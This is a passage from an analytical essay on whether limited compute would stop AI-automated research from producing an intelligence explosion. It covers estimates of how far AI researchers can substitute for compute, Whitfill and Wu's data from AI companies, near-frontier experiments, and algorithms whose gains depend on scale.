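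Economic data also count workers but don't account for them becoming smarter or thinking faster. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times, which already exceeds the maximum speedup of 5.7 times from unlimited labour with a σ of 0.71 and equal weights. If this guess is right, at least one of these assumptions is wrong for AI research.

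The sceptic's best answer is that, in the formula, greater intelligence or speed runs into the same maximum as a larger number of researchers if it only adds to L. Smarter researchers escape the limit only by learning more from each experiment, which has the same effect as more compute. The best human researchers probably do learn more from each experiment, but that does not show how much more improvement is possible once AI systems choose experiments as well as those researchers do.

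The most consequential objection is that experiments come to require less compute. When training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips. If the number of AI researchers doubles at the same time, both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever σ is. An explosion then requires only an r above 1, even if σ is close to 0.

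Sceptics can answer that experiments must grow with the models they are meant to improve. A *near-frontier experiment* is a test run that uses a sizeable fraction of the compute of the largest current training run. Whitfill and Wu explain that better algorithms do not let a developer run more of these, because they raise the effective scale of experiments and of the largest training runs by the same factor. If research progress depends only on near-frontier experiments, their number is fixed and σ matters again.

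Forethought thinks this answer is too strong. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did. A sceptic could still say that other changes hid the effects of the shortage, since leading developers hired rapidly and each new scale of hardware offered new easy improvements. The disagreement is about whether developers can learn enough from small experiments.

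If σ is below 1, one scarce input is enough to hold back everything else. Forethought thinks this may not describe AI research well, because there are several routes to better systems and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. Besides running smaller or better-designed experiments, a developer could improve the *scaffolding*, the software around a trained model that gives it tools and organises its work, or use models to produce training data for their successors. Yet these routes also use compute, since a developer has to run the model many times to test new scaffolding, and producing data takes inference compute. A route that needs little compute may also offer few improvements, in which case it would speed up progress only briefly.

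Forethought also finds the limits implied by the economic estimates implausibly low. It regards a maximum speed-up below 10 as implausible and one below 30 as somewhat implausible, which with equal weights suggests a σ above about 0.8. It argues that a developer with unlimited cognitive labour could shrink experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the process, while a washing-machine factory would gain far less from such measures. But a judgement about the maximum speed-up does not determine σ, because the maximum also depends on γ and λ. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, a σ of 0.83 gives a maximum of 7.6, even before allowing for duplicated effort. Forethought accepts that a sceptic could reasonably defend a low maximum.

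Forethought thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. It argues that differences within this range matter little while AI supplies 10 to 1,000 times as much cognitive labour as people do. But at 1,000 times, research effort is 32 times today's level if σ is 1 and only 10 times if σ is 0.83. The condition for acceleration also differs between the two values, even before AI labour reaches that level. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that an explosion will happen despite compute bottlenecks, but it counts only a rise in effective training compute of at least 100,000-fold in under a year, without more hardware. A developer could miss a dangerous amount of progress well below that threshold.

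Most of the objections weaken the case for a low σ but are not evidence for a high one. They make 0.7 an unreliable guide to AI research, but a sceptic's argument does not depend on that exact value. Any σ below 1 eventually stops the acceleration if better software does not reduce the compute that useful experiments need.

### Whether compute is fixed

All these limits apply to a fixed stock of chips, but Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it increases by about 10% in a month, by about half in four months and elevenfold in two years. Growth has since slowed. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown may reflect only a lull between two generations of Nvidia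 chips.

The normal pace of research already depends on growth in compute. When labour is abundant and σ is below 1, the maximum research effort rises in proportion to compute. But faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so if compute keeps growing at its usual rate, software progress eventually falls back to the pace that this growth can sustain. A developer would have to add chips faster than usual to sustain a faster pace.

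Developers can add some compute by renting chips that already exist. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of at least a million H100s then (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit of computing power). By May 2026, it had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an existing data centre owned by its competitor xAI, which added the equivalent of about 300,000 more.

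Extra chips are especially valuable when labour is abundant. With ten times today's labour and a σ of 0.71, 30% more compute raises research effort by about 20%, while 30% more labour raises it by only 7%. A developer could also move chips to experiments from other uses, but it would gain little by shortening or postponing final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute for such runs in 2024. Taking chips from paying customers could free up more but would reduce revenue.

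Renting has limits too. According to Epoch AI, a chip shortage raised rental prices by about 30% in the first months of 2026. To get more compute than they can rent, developers need new data centres and chip factories, and Epoch AI expects the lead times for these to lengthen as projects grow. Even after new chips are delivered, a cloud company may need weeks or months to bring them into use. Compute is therefore close to fixed during a delay of a few weeks, but a developer with enough money can get more over several months.

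Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which, over years, more capable models bring in more revenue, which buys more compute for the next models. They think this is clearly happening within individual companies. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025. The world's total computing power grew only about threefold in 2025, so the leading developers' share was rising. If Anthropic and OpenAI together started with 20% and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would use about 80% within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year, from a level that may already be around $1 trillion.

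New chips may also increase the supply of AI researchers faster than the supply of experiments. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts one-year growth at 2.6-fold for computing capacity and 4.6-fold for capacity to run AI agents. The second measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips. If experiments depend mainly on raw computing power, compute for testing ideas will become scarcer relative to AI researchers even as the stock of chips grows.

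## Estimates of how far cognitive labour can replace compute

The value of σ that sceptics borrow from manufacturing is uncertain. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of labour markets in developing countries, gives the American estimate as 0.5 to 0.7. Whitfill and Wu instead estimated σ from the behaviour of AI companies.

### Inferring σ from prices

Their method relies on how strongly companies shift towards compute when it becomes cheaper relative to wages. For a company that minimises its costs, the CES function implies:

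ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

Here K is research compute, L is the number of researchers, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. When p halves, compute per researcher rises by 41% if σ is 0.5, doubles if σ is 1 and rises sixfold if σ is 2.58.

When compute gets cheaper, the share of the budget spent on it stays constant if σ is 1, because the larger quantity bought offsets the lower price. The share falls if σ is below 1 and rises if σ is above 1. If companies spend a growing share of their budgets on compute as its price falls, this suggests that σ is above 1.

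### Data from four companies

Whitfill and Wu collected yearly figures for DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. Each observation is one company in one year. Their main regressions use 27 observations, although the periods they list contain only 25. They assume that AI systems did no research before 2025, so L includes only people.

| Quantity | Source | Main weakness |
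|---|---|---|
| Researchers | PitchBook's estimates of total staff | Includes operations and product staff |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's list of notable models, added up by company and year | Repeats the previous year's figure if a company released no major model |
| Research compute | One-third of training compute | Rests on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 |
| Wages | Financial statements for DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018), otherwise job adverts, salary websites and news reports | Involves much estimation outside the financial statements |
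| Price of compute | Rental prices of the chips each company probably used, per unit of computation | Involves guesswork about the mix of chips |

Some of these weaknesses are harmless, because only errors that change over time distort the estimate of σ. If researchers always made up half of a company's staff, using total staff would change the constant in the equation but not σ. Permanent differences between companies don't matter either, because the regressions compare each company with itself in other years.

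### Opposite results from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimate a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they use raw compute. If that is right, labour could make up for fixed compute quite easily.

They also ran a regression that assumes companies need near-frontier experiments rather than compute as such. A company's research compute divided by its training compute gives the number of full-scale experiments it could run. (If small experiments help predict the results of large ones, the effective number is higher, but this doesn't affect σ as long as the benefit is constant.) This version adds training compute to the regression as a control, which lowers the estimate of σ to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

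The results differ because compute became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose that the price of compute falls to a tenth while wages stay the same. A company's training compute and research compute both grow 1,000-fold, and its staff triples. It now spends 100 times as much on compute and three times as much on wages. Compute takes up more of the budget despite being cheaper, which implies a σ of about 2.5. But a full-scale experiment now needs 1,000 times as much compute, so it costs 100 times as much. Experiments became more expensive and took up more of the budget, which suggests that the company can't easily replace them with staff. If we count experiments instead of compute, σ is only about 0.2.

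Whitfill and Wu's standard errors are probably too small, because they are based on comparisons between only four companies. When Whitfill and Wu also simulated errors in the data, the standard errors rose to 0.66 for raw compute and 0.42 for near-frontier experiments. These give rough 95% ranges for σ of 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute and −0.9 to 0.7 for near-frontier experiments. The near-frontier range excludes a σ of 1 but just reaches the value from manufacturing.

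The authors repeated both regressions with other samples and methods. The table gives σ with the original type of standard error in brackets.

| Version | Observations | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
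| Adjusted price of compute | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Something else, such as researchers becoming more productive, may have raised both wages and compute use. To address this, the estimate in the last row uses only the changes in relative prices that follow from local pay for skilled workers.

Two of the estimates for raw compute differ qualitatively from the others, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. The estimate for 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out a σ below 1, and the estimate that uses an adjusted price is below 1.

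### The missing figures for research compute

The weakest step is the assumption about research compute. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu apply this ratio to every company and year, and call the result the coarsest of their variables. If final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, as another source estimates, the ratio of research to training compute would be nine to one instead of one to three, though the two sources may define training differently.

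A wrong but constant ratio would not affect σ, but the ratio may have changed, and the data cannot be used to check. With research compute fixed at a third of training compute, every company can run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. The regression is meant to estimate how companies trade experiments against researchers, but the number of experiments never varies. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate "badly wrong".

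A little algebra shows what the regression measures instead. With T for training compute and b for its coefficient, the equation is:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + b ln T + constant

Since K is always T/3, we can replace it and rearrange:

ln L = −σ ln(w/p) + (1−b) ln T + constant

Because research compute has dropped out of the equation, the estimate of σ depends only on how staff numbers changed with relative prices at a given level of training compute. A σ of −0.10 means that staff numbers were about 0.1% higher when wages were 1% higher relative to the price of compute. Staff numbers may have followed prices so weakly because companies hired whenever they raised money, or because they needed more people to sell their products. Neither explanation would be much evidence about experiments. The regression explains 98% of the variation in compute per employee, but this is weak support for the estimate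 because training compute is on both sides of the equation.

The model also fails a rough check. It requires b to equal 1−σ, or 1.10, which would mean that staff numbers fell slightly as training compute grew. But in Whitfill and Wu's data, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024. Changes in relative prices cannot explain this growth, because at a σ of −0.10 even a tenfold change would add only 27% to staff. The true value of b, which Whitfill and Wu do not report, is therefore probably below 1, which contradicts the model.

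The estimate for raw compute has a related problem. It is based on how training compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper, but companies also scaled up training because larger models performed better. The regression can wrongly count that scaling as a response to prices, so the true σ could be well below 2.58. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that growth in training compute accounts for much of the variation in their data.

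When they first posted the analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, they leaned towards the estimate for near-frontier experiments. They reasoned that if raw compute were the right measure, controlling for training compute should not change σ. They added that this reasoning was far from conclusive, since a control can make a misspecified model worse. Here the control is also part of the dependent variable, so it can change σ even if raw compute is the right measure. The later paper does not favour either estimate.

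### Do companies' budgets reveal σ?

Even with perfect data, the method works only if companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for a given research output. One forum commenter doubted that they do. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. Yet the company spent more on chips. He estimated that the ratio of the two kinds of spending differed ninefold from what cost minimisation would predict. The authors replied with figures for OpenAI in 2024, which were $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. Those figures would still leave an almost fourfold discrepancy.

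Several factors could explain such a gap. Companies obtained some of their compute through partnerships, perhaps not at market prices, and paid employees largely in shares whose value changed enormously. They may also have bought chips to serve customers or to prepare for automated research. New staff need training and management, which makes rapid hiring more expensive than the wages alone. The authors agreed that such costs could bias σ and suggested controlling for earlier staff numbers.

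A repeat of the study with newer data would also have to account for shortages. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reported that leading developers feared they had spent too little on compute or had not secured enough power, chips and data centres. If a company cannot buy all the compute it wants, its mix of inputs partly reflects the shortage.

Another commenter calculated that the study's method put OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million, when the company had spent at least $1 billion. The authors replied that understating compute would not affect σ if the factor was constant or unrelated to prices, but they thought the gap should make readers less certain of the estimates.

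### Counting better algorithms

The adjusted price in the table comes from the same discussion. Better algorithms let a company test more ideas with the same chips, so the cost of an experiment falls faster than the rental price of a chip. The authors agreed and recalculated σ on the assumption that algorithms became twice as efficient every eight months. This cut the estimate for raw compute from 2.58 to 0.89. Allowing for errors in the data, the rough 95% range is 0.65 to 1.13, so compute and cognitive labour could be either complements or substitutes.

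However, the revised equation posted on the forum appears to correct only for the change in the effective price of compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, that price halves, but each researcher's effective compute also doubles. Including both changes would give a σ of roughly 1.5, if prices, efficiency and compute per researcher all grew at steady rates. The evidence from raw compute therefore still supports substitution, but less strongly than the main estimate suggests.

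The forum discussion also refined the argument that σ matters little for an explosion if better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. Participants distinguished the efficiency of running AI researchers from the efficiency of running experiments. If σ is below 1, whichever improves more slowly limits the pace of research. The two could easily improve at different rates, since AI researchers mainly need efficient inference and most experiments need efficient training. Near-frontier experiments don't get the compute savings unless the company stops increasing the size of the models it wants to improve.

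### Alternatives to a constant elasticity

The CES function assumes that σ stays the same however much labour a company adds. The authors acknowledged on the forum that σ might change. If it started above 1 and later fell below it, progress could accelerate for a while and then fade. The amount of compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard limit, which is some evidence against a very low σ for raw compute. This evidence is weaker for near-frontier experiments.

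Some critics want to set the CES function aside altogether. They object that it describes how inputs combine at one moment, while an explosion depends on how today's discoveries affect tomorrow's research. They prefer a growth equation in which each discovery can make both chips and AI researchers more useful. With compute fixed and AI doing all the research, it can be written as:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ(γa + (1−γ)b) − β)

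When algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, experimental compute becomes a% more useful and AI researchers become b% more useful. Progress accelerates if the exponent is positive. With the earlier values of 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, a weight on compute (γ) of two-thirds, and a b of 1, the exponent is −0.05 if experiments gain nothing from better algorithms (a = 0), so progress slows down. Raising a to just 0.25 makes the exponent +0.05, which is enough for progress to accelerate. Nobody has measured b for fully automated research, and the critics consider it the most important unknown.

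The objection does not quite apply to Whitfill and Wu, who already put the CES function inside a growth equation and leave out only the gain to experiments, a. But the critics' own equation multiplies powers of labour and compute, which fixes σ at 1. This builds in the assumption that more thinking always helps, which the sceptic disputes.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead assumes that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, which rules out an explosion from software alone. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), from October, divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Its elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one task replaces another, so it isn't comparable with an elasticity between labour and compute. The paper leaves a full account of compute's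 roles to future research.

### How to measure σ directly

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, still described the evidence on σ as inconclusive in September 2026. They ask companies to publish how much compute they use for experiments, broken down by year and type of research. These figures would replace the one-third assumption but would not show whether companies choose their inputs efficiently.

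A randomised trial would avoid that problem. A company could randomly assign its research teams different numbers of researchers and different compute budgets, then compare their progress. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned such trials. Epoch AI has also argued for experiments. It says existing data omit the ideas that companies take from academia and come from a period when inputs grew far more slowly than they would in an explosion. It proposes randomising compute budgets and testing whether methods discovered in small training runs also work in large ones. But a full-scale test needs as much compute as a leading developer's largest run, so few organisations could run one.

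Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper designs. One is to run the trial with AI systems instead of human researchers. The other is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. In principle, those three answers are enough to calculate the weight on compute, the penalty for duplicated effort, and σ.

In practice, doubling is too small a change to settle the dispute. Suppose a manager expects research to go 1.5 times as fast if both inputs double, and the inputs have equal weights. Doubling the researchers alone would then speed up research as follows:

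| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.2 | 1.10 times | 1.11 times |
| σ = 0.7 | 1.21 times | 1.67 times |
| σ = 1 | 1.22 times | 1.96 times |

A manager might notice a σ near 0, but nobody could reliably distinguish 1.21 from 1.22. Questions about a tenfold increase would separate the values better, although few managers have experienced one. Such an increase would be easier to test with AI researchers, because a company can add copies far more easily than it can hire people.

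Existing benchmarks contain parts of such a trial. *TasteVal* (October 2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments. An AI researcher has 40 hours on one H100 chip and must finish within 120 hours. A separate coding agent runs the experiments. Everyone gets the same budget, so the results can't be used to estimate σ. Repeating the test with 10 and 160 chip-hours, and with one and many AI researchers, would show how far extra thinking makes up for less compute, at least in small experiments.

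*MLS-Bench* (May 2026) tested whether AI agents could use a compute budget well. In its standard version, agents could train a language model with 345 million parameters three times. In another version, they could divide the compute from two of those runs among experiments of different sizes. They generally did worse in this second version, despite having more options. This counts against the idea that AI researchers can save compute by choosing better experiments, but it may reflect the limited skill of the agents available. More capable models could need fewer experiments to learn the same thing.

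Surveys so far have not directly asked how far cognitive labour can replace compute. *Resource Democratization* surveyed more than 500 AI researchers about the constraints on their work and found that they worried more about talent and data than about access to compute. But if AI supplied the missing talent, compute could become the scarcer input. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* comes closer, because it asked researchers in interviews how efficiency gains might get around a compute bottleneck. Their answers are guesses about a hypothetical future, whereas managers asked about their own teams could draw on projects that had gained staff or lost chips.

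## Whether useful experiments must be run at large scale

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at close to zero when they counted near-frontier experiments and well above 1 when they counted raw compute. Which count is right depends on how large an experiment must be to help researchers improve the next model.

### Experiments on a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has 10,000 units of compute a year for experiments and uses another 10,000 for its largest training run. With current algorithms, it needs 10 units to train a test model as capable as a certain older model. A near-frontier experiment, here a tenth of the largest run, takes 1,000 units. The table shows how many experiments of each size the developer could run if it used all its experimental compute on that size.

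| Change | Tests at the older model's level | Tests at a tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10 |
| Algorithms twice as efficient | 2,000 | 10 |
| Algorithms ten times as efficient | 10,000 | 10 |
| Twice the compute for experiments only | 2,000 | 20 |
| Twice the compute for experiments and the largest run | 2,000 | 10 |

Better algorithms don't change the last column because they improve the largest run as much as the test. Without more chips, the developer can run more near-frontier experiments only by making its largest run smaller.

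### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, about 10% of it on the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI based the total on documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. Because the research cost was spread over several years, Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which makes $2 billion for 2024. It added training and research together because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them. It estimated the cost of the final runs from their likely size. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days.

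Researchers often describe the other 90% as experiments, but it also covers producing synthetic data and training models that OpenAI never released.

Two Chinese developers show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, took the companies' spending from their stock-market filings, estimated the cost of their final training runs, and found that these runs made up 12.3% of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Companies behind the frontier might be expected to need fewer experiments because they can copy what works, but only MiniMax's higher share fits that idea.

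These figures don't show how large the experiments were, but they do limit how many of a given size OpenAI could have run. The $4.5 billion that it did not spend on final runs would have paid for nine repeats of all that year's final runs together, 90 experiments a tenth of that size, or 900 a hundredth of that size. Over a detection delay of four months, the limits would be three, 30 or 300. The true numbers were lower, because some of the money went on other work and because, as Denain and Wu point out, experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. If a useful test needs a tenth of a full run, a few dozen AI researchers could use up the whole budget, but if a ten-thousandth is enough, OpenAI could have run up to 30,000 tests in four months.

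The limit has probably loosened since. Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2025 spending on research and development compute at a projected $9 billion, and the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. OpenAI could therefore run more experiments of a given size relative to its latest model.

### AI researchers compete with their own experiments

Running AI systems as researchers also takes chips. OpenAI says the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. A rise from 0.1% to 10% would divert many chips from experiments, but a rise from 0.01% to 1% would hardly matter. OpenAI didn't give the starting or ending share, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what any developer spends on inference for research.

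The best way to divide the chips depends on σ. Suppose that AI systems do all the thinking, that labour and experiments have equal weights in the CES function, and that an even split is best at first. If better software then lets each chip run n times as many AI researchers, the developer gets the most research effort when:

inference compute / experimental compute = n^(σ−1)

If n is 100, the best share of chips to give AI researchers falls from 50% to 9% when σ is 0.5, stays at 50% when σ is 1, and rises to 99% when σ is 2. So when experiments are hard to replace and AI researchers come to need fewer chips, a developer should use the freed chips for experiments instead of running as many researchers as it can.

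OpenAI's rising share is weak evidence of a high σ, because its models had only recently become good enough to take over coding from people, and a company that replaces human coders with AI will spend more on inference at any σ. The share will be more informative once AI systems already do most of the thinking. For now, using less compute for inference would probably free up few chips for experiments. Even if automated researchers used 10% of research compute and then needed none, the compute left for experiments would grow by only 11%.

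Some research avoids the problem because it doesn't involve training a new model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously made several improvements to the efficiency of its own inference. Engineers can test such changes on an existing model. However, the possible gains from some of these improvements are limited. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, code that already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip can become at most twice as fast.

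### Algorithms that work better at scale

Experiments may also have to be large because the benefits of the best algorithms appear only in large runs. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace that gain to particular inventions.

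Gundlach and colleagues measured each invention by its *compute-equivalent gain*. If an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 20, the gain is five. Researchers usually treat the gain as constant, but Gundlach and colleagues let it vary with the amount of compute.

The researchers began with a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They swapped individual components for older versions and measured how much more compute the model needed. Most swaps raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, suggested a 21.7-fold improvement. When the researchers combined the changes in one model, they measured only a 7.9-fold improvement.

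Next, they trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each type:

avoidable error = constant × compute^(−α)

Avoidable error is the part of a model's prediction error that a better model could remove. The exponent α, which measures how quickly this error falls as compute grows, was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so Transformers benefit more from each increase in compute. Their advantage over LSTMs was 7.9-fold at an avoidable error of 3.4 and 29-fold at 2.5, which takes more compute to reach. Transformers with four components from around 2017 had an α of 0.089, almost the same as modern ones, so the later refinements to those components bring roughly the same gain at any scale.

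The benefit of changing how developers divide compute between model size and training data also depends on scale. Developers are thought to have followed a 2020 rule that favoured larger models, until a 2022 paper showed that they should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results in runs of the size used to derive the first, but the newer rule gives better results in larger runs.

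Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the training compute of notable models in 2023.

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Gain in efficiency | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold | Yes |
| Better division of compute between model size and data | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Other inventions they counted | 2.6-fold | No |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | Mostly |

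The scale-dependent inventions account for an efficiency gain of about 1,300-fold, or more than ten of the nearly 12 doublings. In a very small run of 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

The exact totals are unreliable because they are extrapolated from experiments that used tens of thousands of times less compute than the 2023 models. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold, though most of it would still depend on scale. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs, which few researchers have tried to scale up. The 3,360-fold total is lower than the earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test, might explain some of the gap, but the earlier estimate may also be about ten times too high.

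Gundlach and colleagues also stopped at 2023 and left out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from successes and failures on tasks. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that reinforcement learning also works better at scale, since a small model may succeed too rarely to learn much, but finds no conclusive evidence. It also argues that the paper understates scale dependence, because it assigns a constant twofold gain to mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of a network at a time. Other studies put that gain at 7-fold or 20-fold and found that it grows with compute.

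### If training compute stopped growing

Past progress is a poor guide to research on fixed compute because the gains from better algorithms can depend on scale. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a developer trains the same type of Transformer every year with more and more compute. Its algorithms stay the same, yet they appear to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, and no more efficient when compared with an ordinary Transformer. The apparent progress comes from the growth in compute and would stop if compute stopped growing.

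Using figures from an earlier version of the paper, Forethought estimates that between 2017 and 2025 efficiency doubled about every seven months if we count the growth in compute, but only every 13 months at a constant 10^18 operations. Almost all of the progress at constant compute came from the invention of the Transformer. Without another invention of that importance, doublings would take far longer.

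On these figures, an r estimated from past progress would fall by almost half when compute is fixed. Applying that full reduction to Forethought's median of 1.2 would bring it well below 1, but it would also count much of the same effect twice, because the median has already been lowered to account for the easy improvements that come with new hardware.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration makes no such allowance. They set the threshold at a 15% rise in research effort for each point on the capabilities index, assuming that efficiency triples each year. If efficiency grew only 2.1-fold a year, the average rate that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for 2012 to 2023, the threshold would rise to about 23%. At 1.5-fold, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues attribute to Gundlach's paper for small runs, it would be about 42%. Both calculations keep Cunningham and colleagues'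 assumption that research effort triples each year. The higher thresholds make it less likely that today's models can sustain an acceleration without more compute.

Progress could also build up unseen. The usual model multiplies algorithmic efficiency (A) by training compute (T) to get capability. Cunningham and colleagues offer an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 100, either formula gives 10,000. If AI researchers then raise A to 1,000 while T stays at 100, the usual formula gives 100,000, but the alternative still gives 10,000 because the developer lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. Once T also reaches 1,000, both formulas give a million, so in the alternative a tenfold rise in compute raises capability 100-fold. A developer that measured only its models' capabilities would see no progress until the new chips arrived, and then a sudden jump.

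The leading companies show no sign of halting their compute growth. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If chip deliveries paused for a few months, developers would still have all the benefits of their current scale.

Forethought points out that scale dependence could even make fast progress on fixed compute more likely. Each new scale may make a different set of algorithms worth using. If so, researchers can infer little from slow progress at 10^18 operations about how many improvements remain to be found at 10^27, roughly today's frontier. Developers may have explored that larger scale only briefly before moving on to the next.

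### Whether small experiments are enough

Forethought argued against the need for near-frontier experiments on the grounds that algorithms had kept improving while such experiments became scarcer. It gave no figures, but Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that the compute used in training runs grows four- to fivefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold. If training compute grows 4.5-fold, the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run falls by about a quarter each year.

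Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken this argument. If much of the measured progress came from using existing methods at larger scale, that progress would have continued even if the shortage of large experiments had slowed the discovery of new methods. The shortage was also milder at the leading developers, whose share of the world's compute was growing.

A better argument is that researchers can extrapolate from small runs. In the scaling experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the final runs took only three days on eight V100s, an old type of Nvidia chip, but they showed that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. Seeing this trend required comparing several small sizes, since a single size would have shown only a modest improvement, and the results weren't precise enough to predict the gain at full scale. Gundlach and colleagues also knew which invention to test, while researchers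 who must choose among hundreds of untested ideas can't measure a trend so carefully for each one.

Extrapolation has also misled developers. The 2020 rule for dividing compute came from runs that were too small, and the error mattered more as models grew. Later researchers traced it partly to the analysis, which left out some of the models' parameters and handled the start of training badly. More careful analysis could therefore have corrected at least part of the error without larger runs. Small tests can also overstate how much a method will help at scale. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering out poor training data helps small runs, but the benefit shrinks with scale until it is best not to filter at all.

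Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the findings on scale. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. They had little reason to look for methods that work best with little compute. If compute became scarce for a long time, or if a developer asked an AI system to improve itself using a fixed set of chips, researchers might look for such methods, as university researchers already do to some extent.

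This explanation is plausible, and existing data can't rule it out. Gundlach and colleagues mostly tested inventions that large developers had adopted, so they would have missed methods that help only small runs. But the explanation applies better to a long shortage than to a detection delay, because a developer that expects more chips within months still has good reason to look for algorithms that suit its next, larger run.

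### What would settle the question

Researchers could repeat the scaling experiments with much larger runs and with inventions made after 2023, especially in reinforcement learning. If the gains were the same at every size, that would suggest that progress can continue on fixed compute. Gains that grew with size would support the sceptics, but not show whether researchers need large runs to discover the inventions or only to benefit from them.

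Developers could use their own records to show whether useful experiments must be run at large scale. For each method in a released model, they could publish the size of the experiment that persuaded them to adopt it and how well smaller tests had predicted the result. If tests using a thousandth of the largest run's compute usually picked the right methods, a shortage of near-frontier experiments would hardly slow research. If many methods that looked promising in small tests failed at a tenth of full scale, the shortage would seriously limit research.

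A different experiment could test whether efficiency in small runs has improved slowly because developers had little incentive to improve it. A company could ask some of its teams, or groups of AI researchers, to train the best possible model on a small, fixed budget. If efficiency then improved much faster than the 1.5-fold a year that small runs have gained in the past, the lack of incentive would be a good explanation for the slow progress. Public contests to train a small model as fast as possible, such as the one based on NanoGPT, already resemble this test, but researchers would still have to show that the winning methods work in larger runs.

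## How long training runs take

The sceptic's third premise is that even a developer with plenty of compute has to wait for a training run to finish before its AI researchers improve. But the wait depends partly on compute, since a developer with more chips can often finish a run sooner.

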